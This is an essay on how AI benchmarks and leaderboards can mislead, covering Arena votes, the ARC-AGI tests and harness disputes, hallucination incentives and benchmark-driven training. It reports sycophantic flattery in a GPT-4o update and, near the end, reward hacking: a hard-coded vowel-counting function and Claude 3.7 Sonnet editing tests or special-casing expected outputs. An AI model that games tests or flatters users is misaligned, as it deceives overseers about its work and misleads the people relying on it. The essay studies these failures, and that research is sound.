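For some requests, a first impression is most of what matters. If someone asks for a joke and votes for the response that made them laugh, the vote reflects what they wanted. But someone who asks for a letter to a landlord votes before sending it. They may learn a month later that the friendlier letter they voted for left out the sentence that would have got their deposit back, but their vote still counts in favour of the model that wrote it.

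Nguyen holds that people learn what they value by trying things and noticing how they feel afterwards. If so, votes may come too early, because someone who votes on two answers has read them but hasn't yet used either. The vote could still match what the person would say later, and for simple requests it probably does. But a lab that tunes its models to win votes will favour whatever is attractive on first reading, so votes will gradually diverge from users' later judgments even if they matched at the start.

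Arena has begun to measure what people do with a model's work as well as what they say about it. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks by signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. These signals reflect use more closely than votes do, but they have their own errors. A download is only a sign that the user expected the file to be useful. Another signal gave models credit for fixing mistakes after a user corrected them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena noticed this and changed the formula in September.

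A more direct test would be to ask a sample of voters again a week later, after they had sent the letter or run the code. Very few would need to change their minds to affect the ranking. A 30-point lead means that about 54 of every 100 voters preferred the leader, so the leader would fall behind if five of those 54 switched and nobody switched the other way. For the 7-point lead at the top of the November ranking, two in every 100 would be enough.

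## What happens when a benchmark is presented as a test of general intelligence?

Arena presents its text ranking as a guide to everyday chat. Other benchmarks make a much larger claim, that a high score is progress towards general intelligence. Several AI labs say they want to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which has no agreed definition but usually means a system that can learn or do almost anything a person can. If a test shares its name with that goal, a lab can easily mistake the test for the goal. The lab's staff could work for years to raise the score while sincerely saying that they were pursuing intelligence, which would be application capture.

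### A museum of everything

Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks for general ability to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* storybook that is supposed to contain "everything in the whole wide world". Grover walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. They argue that these benchmarks are also finite and rather arbitrary collections. However many tasks designers add, the benchmarks leave out most of what people do with language or eyesight.

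A finite test can be a good one. A poll of 1,000 people, for example, can represent a whole country because pollsters can draw names at random from a list of voters. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence, so test designers can't sample them the same way. They also can't test every combination of task features, because the number of items needed grows exponentially with the number of features, as Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. A test that covers mazes of ten widths and ten heights needs 100 mazes. Adding ten wall layouts for each size raises that to 1,000, and a test with ten features, each with ten possible values, would need ten billion.

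A benchmark also needs construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Raji and colleagues discuss GLUE, a collection of language tasks. People who know a language can use it for any task that involves it, and GLUE's creators wanted to test whether models have a similarly general skill. But a model could do well by learning each GLUE task separately. To rule this out, the designers would need a theory of what understanding a language involves and tasks that test each part of that understanding. Raji and colleagues say general benchmarks instead tend to be "samples of convenience", built from whatever their designers could easily get.

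Raji and colleagues argue that general benchmarks now help people make grand promises, although DARPA adopted shared tests to deflate such promises. They don't object to all benchmarks. DARPA's evaluations in the 1980s covered narrow jobs such as speech recognition, so anyone could ask whether the test resembled the job. "Language understanding" is not a particular job, so there is nothing to compare the test with.

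Burden recommends measuring a system's limits instead of its average score. For mazes, this could mean reporting the largest maze a system can reliably solve, a figure that wouldn't change if someone added a hundred easy mazes to the test. This requires knowing what makes a task hard, and nobody has a scale of difficulty for intelligence in general.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than as performance at any particular skill. By this definition, a program that plays chess superbly after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after one afternoon. A test of intelligence could then set tasks that nobody has practised and measure how quickly the test-taker learns them, so it would not have to cover every skill.

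Chollet built such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. A non-profit he co-founded, the ARC Prize Foundation, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper about the latest version. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains several shapes and the second contains only the largest. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

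The designers tried to make preparation useless. Every task has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. Each task also gives too few examples for a program to learn the rule from statistical patterns. The tasks assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is. Official scores come from tasks that the foundation keeps hidden.

Raji and colleagues' objection still applies in a narrower form, because a system that quickly learns rules about coloured grids may be slow to learn a trade. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, an ARC score supports a claim about intelligence only if we can extrapolate from these puzzles to other unfamiliar problems, and then justify the conceptual step from those problems to intelligence itself. The evidence for both steps has to come from outside the test.

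### The first two versions

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years. In a 2020 Kaggle contest, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Even a modest score could therefore come from a method very unlike the efficient learning that Chollet calls intelligence. Language models that answered straight away did badly, however large they were. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5%, using models that continued training on each task as they attempted it.

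OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, were the breakthrough. OpenAI announced o3's results in December 2024 and had included public ARC tasks in the model's training. This was legitimate, since the public tasks are meant for practice and o3 still had to solve hidden ones. But Chollet's definition of intelligence makes practice matter more than it does on other tests. If two people learn a puzzle equally fast and one has already solved hundreds like it, the one with less practice has shown more intelligence.

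The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its tasks take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per task, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC scores for their models in 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra listed scores on version 2 of 95.0% for the new model and 92.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The contest limited entrants' computing power, so not all of the rise from 24% reflects better methods.

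The foundation suspects that some of the rise came from practice. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a lab could defeat the precautions by having a model invent tasks of the same kind, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, the hidden ones look familiar to the model even though it has never seen them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both versions, "either incidentally or intentionally".

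The ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC tasks, which are given to models as grids of numbers. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor which colour each number represents, yet in its reasoning the model matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. Gemini's training data clearly included ARC tasks, but people have discussed these publicly since 2019, so the model could have learned the colours from ordinary web text. The example doesn't show that Google generated practice tasks, or that practice raised the score.

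### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions, so it has to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

To keep the games different, the designers checked whether one program that solved two games could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

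The score measures how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The formula is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns about a quarter of the marks. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, while the best AI systems scored about 0.5% at launch. This contrast exaggerates the gap, because a person can solve a game without scoring 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the ARC Prize Foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

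The public games may also be a poor test. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, reports that strategies requiring no intelligence, such as repeating one action, work on all 25 of them, and concludes that only the private games are a real test. The foundation accepts that random play sometimes wins a game's easy opening level, but it checked that a million random steps never won a later level. Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games under the official conditions, so these strategies may not get a player very far.

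### The harness dispute

In a July 2026 post, OpenAI argued that the official harness caused much of Sol's poor result. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move. Sol could still see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plan behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted its oldest parts too.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One carries the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without further training.

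When Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it in two ways, described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses for official results:

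| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | **62.7%** | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, how long Astra reasoned hardly affected its score. With no reasoning effort, it still scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. That setting presumably left little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain there probably came from better handling of the game's history. The Standard harness kept only a few notes after each move, which would make a person play badly too.

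OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. Astra still improves on Sol by about 55 points, and the harness accounts for the remaining 37 points of the gap in the table. OpenAI added a footnote about the settings behind the 99.9%, but not one for the 7.8%.

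The two harnesses suit different purposes. A researcher comparing models from several companies needs to test them under identical conditions, while a customer wants to know what a model can do with the features it comes with. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW says it uses documented features any developer can call. Both could be right if any developer can use the features with OpenAI's models but a rival would have to build its own version for its own models.

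Part of a score can also come from strategies that people built into the harness. ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as it could into one harness, which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. Model developers can't normally obtain the hidden games, so the two figures may not cover the same games. OpenAI's two settings contain no knowledge of the games, so 99.9% is better evidence about Astra than a score from a harness with strategies built in.

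### Does 99.9% mean AGI?

OpenAI wrote on its launch page that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it reaches the benchmark's ceiling. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

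The foundation called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote: "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. It also said it had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It expects a future AGI to solve the games on the Standard harness, which Astra did not do.

That position is consistent, because a system that can't learn games most people find easy lacks some general ability, but one that can learn them may still fail at something else. Still, the name ARC-AGI wrongly suggests that passing the test would prove general intelligence, and so did the banner on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), which read "AGI remains unsolved".

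Low scores can mislead too. Burden points out that a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read, though dogs clearly have some intelligence. Sol's 7.8% had a similar problem, since the harness kept discarding what the model had worked out. The score was partly the result of two settings, so it didn't prove that language models can't learn from experience.

Astra also looks less efficient if we count money. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but its best run cost $18,817. The foundation paid human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same sum would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts. Chollet's definition doesn't specify which resource to count. The foundation chose actions, which it calls an "opinionated decision", and on that measure Astra beat the typical person who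 finished a level.

### Two other "last" tests

The name of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, suggests that nobody will need a harder test. In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 57.2% on it with tools, and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 65.0%. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, and OpenAI declared that set saturated too.

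If all these tests measured one general ability, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. Astra scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 (62.7% to 30.2%) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6% to 73.2%), but lower on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 63.6%). None of these scores can represent general ability alone, though this doesn't show that general ability doesn't exist, since a person can also be better at mathematics than at recalling facts.

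Small differences in these tables are not very reliable. TNW reports that OpenAI changed several figures after publication, including Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two Stanford researchers accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", which they define as rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. A researcher at the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely change in the hours before a launch.

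One of the suspicious changes was to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which was 98.6% in a draft OpenAI sent to journalists and 99.9% on the published page. The foundation's table lists both scores, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort, so OpenAI probably just switched to the higher-scoring setting.

Unsolved problems are an obvious replacement for a saturated mathematics test, because no answers exist to leak. OpenAI says Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best limit of 240. This is better evidence of mathematical ability than another point on FrontierMath. But a company can announce the problems its model solves and leave out the rest, so such results don't show how often the model succeeds.

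### Moved goalposts, or a better proxy?

People who think AI is already intelligent often complain that sceptics propose a test of intelligence and then, once a model passes it, decide that it never measured intelligence. The ARC series can look like an example of this, because its makers have replaced the test twice and call the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target". If the gap moves whenever a model closes it, no score could count as success.

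On another reading, the makers treat the test as a proxy and revise it when it stops being useful. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, describes each new version as a response to weaknesses revealed by progress on the last. Version 2 required several steps of reasoning because version 1 had become too easy, and version 3 required exploration because the earlier puzzles had supplied all the information.

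The makers' comments on models that pass help to decide between the two readings. People who move goalposts tend to deny that the old achievement mattered. The foundation credits o1 and o3 with a real advance in reasoning and describes Astra as a "step-function change". It had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game, and it admits that this was wrong for the best models. Chollet's definition has stayed the same. All this fits controlled use of a proxy much better than denial.

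The foundation has an interest in continuing the series because it runs contests and would lose much of its purpose if everyone agreed the problem was solved. It could guard against the first reading by saying in advance what would end the series. By its definition, the gap has closed when designers can no longer find a skill that ordinary people pick up quickly and AI can't, so the series could end then.

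The makers control their proxy but not the labs that cite it. A lab could train for each new version just to raise its score, without ever asking whether its models had become better at learning.

### How could anyone tell what a lab was aiming at?

The clearest evidence of targeting would be a lab's training records, such as orders for thousands of practice games in ARC's format. Even these might be ambiguous, because a lab could believe that practice games teach a model to explore. It matters more whether the skill carries over, which the lab could test by training two copies of a model, one with the games and one without, and testing both on ARC-AGI-3 and on unfamiliar office software. If the games added 40 points on ARC-AGI-3 but only one on the software, they mostly taught skills specific to the test, whereas a 20-point gain on the software would mean they taught something more general.

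Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they could present the same games with different symbols, or as written descriptions, and check whether people still found them equally easy. The model's score should drop only a little if it had learned to explore, but a lot if it had practised on a particular format. New games in the old format would reveal less, because a model trained on millions of similar games would do well on those too.

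In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index, a broader ranking, with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, in *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, reported that Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight. They may have been tuned to the old, more public tasks. But the newspaper also says that the new version suits expensive American models, which may be better at ambiguous work.

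General improvement can explain much of Astra's record. The games it solved were hidden, and ARC Prize found that it wrote compact notes on each game's rules and used them to plan. It also improved on tests that look nothing like ARC. Its score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, and from 55.9% to 88.0% on SRE-Bench, which requires working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Practice on grid games seems unlikely to produce those gains, although OpenAI reported them itself and may have trained for those tests too.

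Independent tests were less favorable to Astra, which scored 61.2 on the version of the Intelligence Index in use at launch, against 60.9 for Sol. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis found that Astra made things up much less often and did better on long projects, but did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A large increase in general intelligence should have raised most of these scores. Google's results fit the idea of broad progress better. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a score of 53 for that model on a later version of the index, 23 points above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though an average can rise that far without every skill improving.

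Astra probably got better at learning unfamiliar games and at a number of other things, but by much less overall than a jump from 7.8% to 99.9% suggests. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that today's reasoning models do best where they already have enough knowledge and a program can check their answers exactly, which might explain such uneven progress. Programs can check answers in games and mathematics, and on many benchmarks, because automatic marking takes little work. They can't do the same for advice to a grieving customer or a judgment about whether an essay is worth writing, so a lab could raise its scores on most "general" tests while making little progress on work like that.

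## How does the pursuit of scores shape the models themselves?

Leaderboards can affect how a language model behaves even if the model is never told about them. Scores can influence what its makers train it on, which answers they reward, which trial version they keep and when they release it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company updates its models. OpenAI starts with a model pretrained on a huge amount of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Staff test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one candidate,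 and test the candidate before release.

| Decision | How a score could influence it | Evidence that this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The team adds material that resembles a test | OpenAI included public ARC tasks in o3's training |
| Reinforcement learning | The team designs tasks or rewards with a test in mind | OpenAI has described adding users' ratings as a reward; the claim that labs imitate benchmarks is second-hand |
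| Choice between versions | The team keeps the version that scores best | Meta tried 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, but outsiders can only infer how it chose |
| Release | Good results outweigh people's doubts | OpenAI has described one such case, a GPT-4o update |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write that labs in effect optimize scores throughout development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. Three of the four did this work at OpenAI, so they were well placed to know, but their statement is general and doesn't document any particular decision.

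### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Choosing between versions of a model by score can change its behaviour even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a lab tests two versions on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Both answer the same 60 correctly. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets ten right. If only right answers count, the second wins by 70 to 60. The lab releases it to customers, even though it confidently gave 30 wrong answers and the first gave none.

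Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading helps explain why models still make things up. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Such guesses originate in pretraining, not in benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce some even if the training text contained no errors. A model can learn spelling because spelling has patterns, but no pattern connects people's names with their birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many are missing altogether, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

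Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and "I don't know" scores zero. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday.

A test can change this by charging for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is then:

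p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version misprints this as 2), so:

p = 0.60: 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60
p = 0.75: 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0
p = 0.90: 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model that is 60% sure should not answer, and one that is 90% sure should. With this scoring, the bold version in the invented example would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, and the cautious one would still score 60.

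Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a passable answer with some invented facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns apply the proposed penalties to its figures:

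| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions if a mistake costs 1 | If a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate but makes nearly three times as many mistakes. A penalty of only 0.05 points per mistake would reverse the ranking. OpenAI released the more cautious model anyway, so a lab can resist the incentive to guess, at least when doing so lowers the score by two points on one test.

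In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues also tested whether grading could lead a lab to reject a useful fix. They had four leading models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they didn't. This reduced mistakes in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a team that ranked models by accuracy would have rejected the fix. When the prompt stated a penalty for mistakes, the fix raised the score at every penalty tested. The experiment demonstrates the incentive clearly, but it doesn't show whether any lab has rejected a fix for this reason.

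### Telling models the stakes

The proposal assumes that a model can adjust its caution when it is told the penalty for a mistake. The four leading models did so to some extent, abstaining more often as the penalty rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the fix, so each would have scored higher by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also reports that average scores turned sharply negative as penalties rose, because models kept answering. An extra sentence telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference.

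The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains more than the stakes do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o hardly affected Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained from fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 made the model abstain from over 80% of questions at the strictest setting.

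*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the effects of a reply instruction and a threshold separately in 12 versions of four small open models. With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained from 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them more cautious, but with the added line, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise, but it also fell without the added line, by 5.5 points, when it had plenty of room.

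In another test, Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037.

These results show how a lab could raise a penalised score without making its model more useful. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 of Moon's versions scored between −1.08 and −0.23 points per question. With the added line they averaged about 0.03, mostly because they answered only 9% of the questions. If they had answered exactly the questions they could get right, they would have averaged about 0.48. The results don't refute Kalai and colleagues, because their proposal is meant to change what labs train for, and nobody had trained these versions to follow stated thresholds.

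Even a model that responds perfectly to penalties needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule can encourage a model to use that estimate but can't supply it. People also rarely say how confident they want an answer to be, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* accepts that tests without a stated scoring rule are closer to ordinary use.

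### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

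Invented numbers show how that can happen. A user asks whether to quit a secure job tomorrow to sell candles. The main signal rates an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Users' clicks rate them 0.4 and 0.9. Training favours whichever answer has the higher weighted average:

Clicks count for 20%: honest 0.72, flattering 0.66
Clicks count for 30%: honest 0.68, flattering 0.69

Raising the weight from zero to 20% leaves the honest answer ahead, so a team that tested this change might call it safe. Another small change, equivalent to ten more percentage points of weight, would then put the honest answer behind. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

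Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The release process had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk. Experienced testers also try each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". None of them explicitly flagged flattery, but some were concerned about the change in tone and said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

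OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" but didn't mention the testers' doubts. The fuller account did mention them, and in it OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give testers' impressions more weight, and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the numbers looked good.

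The decision looks like application capture on a small scale, although no public leaderboard was involved. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage flattery, and the vibe checks were meant to catch problems the numbers missed. Yet when the vibe checks and the numbers conflicted, OpenAI used the numbers to judge whether the model was good. Users' clicks, like Arena votes, mostly reflect first impressions of an answer.

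The quick reversal suggests that OpenAI was not thoroughly captured, because a thoroughly captured company would have cited its contented users and called the update a success. The decision to release the update was also easier to defend than it seems in hindsight, since a few people's vague unease is weak evidence against good results on every test. All of this rests on OpenAI's own account, which includes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks and how much from the other changes.

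### Did labs train for the tests?

In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, released on 25 November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models seem smarter than their economic impact would suggest. Sutskever agreed that this was confusing. He said that models do very well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second, and when asked to fix the second, may bring back the first.

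Sutskever suggested that people might be partly to blame. Pretraining uses all the text a lab can get, so there is little to choose. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to choose the tasks the model will practise, and Sutskever has heard that every company has teams producing new ones. He thinks these teams "inadvertently" "take inspiration from the evals" because they want the model's scores to look great on release. If what a model learns from those tasks also carries over poorly to other work, he said, that "could explain a lot of what's going on".

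Sutskever hedged every step of this explanation and also offered what he called a more whimsical one, that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. Patel, not Sutskever, made the blunter remark that the real reward hackers are human researchers who are too focused on the evals. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, so he knows how labs work. He now runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He describes it as a company for a new age of research, so he has some interest in finding fault with the current approach.

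Some of the evidence fits his suggestion. The Cohere model that Singh and colleagues trained on Arena data improved on Arena's prompts but not on multiple-choice questions, though this was an experiment and doesn't show what labs actually do. GPT-6 Astra's gains on very different kinds of tests are harder to explain this way.

Training tasks could also resemble benchmarks without anyone imitating the benchmarks, because both favour work that a program can mark, such as mathematics and code. Testing models on tasks that are just as easy to mark but are not in any well-known benchmark could help separate the two explanations. If models did equally well on those tasks, imitation would not be the reason they do badly at ordinary work.

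The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Sutskever's story about the two bugs is an anecdote and a score can also make a model look worse than it is. Heiner describes a task on the business benchmark AutomationBench that accepts a phone number in only one format but doesn't specify which. Two Claude models score 20% on it. By his account, one of them gets the number right 80% of the time but is often marked wrong only because of the format. The GPT-4o update is a better-documented example of the more usual mismatch, in which a model does well on tests and badly in use. Neither example shows how much more useful work people get done with a model that scores ten points higher on a benchmark. To measure that, someone would have to randomly give people the older or newer model without saying which, then compare the finished work, including the time spent fixing mistakes.

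### When training for a test teaches the skill

Training for a test isn't always a mistake. Somebody who practises for a typing test learns to type, because there is no other way to do well. Speech recognition improved in much the same way. Its error rates measured how well systems did the job itself, so systems that made fewer errors were more useful.

Sutskever compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. The first student did learn competitive programming, so the training failed only if the aim was to produce a good programmer. A lab that presents a contest score as a measure of general programming skill makes it easy to confuse the two skills.

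Training for a test is most likely to teach a skill when the test closely resembles the actual work and a model can't pass without the skill. Heiner criticizes IFEval, one of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, on both counts. One of its prompts asks for a story that uses the letter I at most once. The grader counts the letter but never checks whether the answer is a story, so training on that prompt would teach a model to avoid the letter whether or not it wrote a story.

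Varied training should help as well, because a model that has seen only a few versions of a task can learn only those versions. Moon trained a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to decide when to answer, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A second copy, trained on four thresholds, answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It also scored above zero at 0.4 and 0.6, which were not in its training. This copy had 50% more training examples, and Moon trained only one like it, so the improvement may not be entirely due to variety.

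Results also depend on the model. At the 0.75 threshold, the two-threshold training did not reliably raise OLMo's score above zero, but it raised the score of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from −0.05 to 0.09 points per question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had failed to train one model to follow every threshold, and that they blamed noisy training or the limited capacity of a single model.

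Moon also tested whether OLMo's new caution would persist after a small change to the prompt. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question, even the copy trained on four thresholds went back to answering 93% of the questions.

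## Do models that cheat on tests repeat what researchers do?

Programmers check code by running it on examples whose answers they already know. Suppose someone asks a model for a function that counts the vowels in a word, and tests it on "cat" (1), "piano" (3) and "tree" (2). The model could return this:

```python
def count_vowels(word):
    answers = {"cat": 1, "piano": 3, "tree": 2}
    return answers.get(word, 0)
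```

The function passes all three tests because it contains their answers. For any other word it returns 0, so it gets "banana" wrong. Programmers call this special-casing. It is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A function that actually counted vowels would get the same score on these tests.

A researcher who keeps adjusting her method until it beats every rival on one test set may lose some of that lead on new examples, even if she never copied an answer.

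Dwarkesh Patel treated cheating by models and benchmark chasing by researchers as the same failure when he told Ilya Sutskever that the real reward hackers are human researchers. How far that is true depends on how models come to cheat and what harm it does. "Cheating", the usual word in this research, means that the model broke the rules of a task, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

### What Anthropic found in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

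AI companies describe a new model's behaviour and safety tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a section on the model's "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". The model typically tried several general solutions first. When these kept failing, it sometimes wrote code that returned the expected values for the difficult tests, or edited the tests to match its output. It often added a comment labelling the special case, which suggests it was not trying to hide what it had done.

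Anthropic traced the special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, when code can earn a reward for passing tests without solving the problem. People who tried the model before release didn't notice it because it was rare in ordinary use. Automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts, and Anthropic partly corrected it before launch.

### Tests that an honest program must fail

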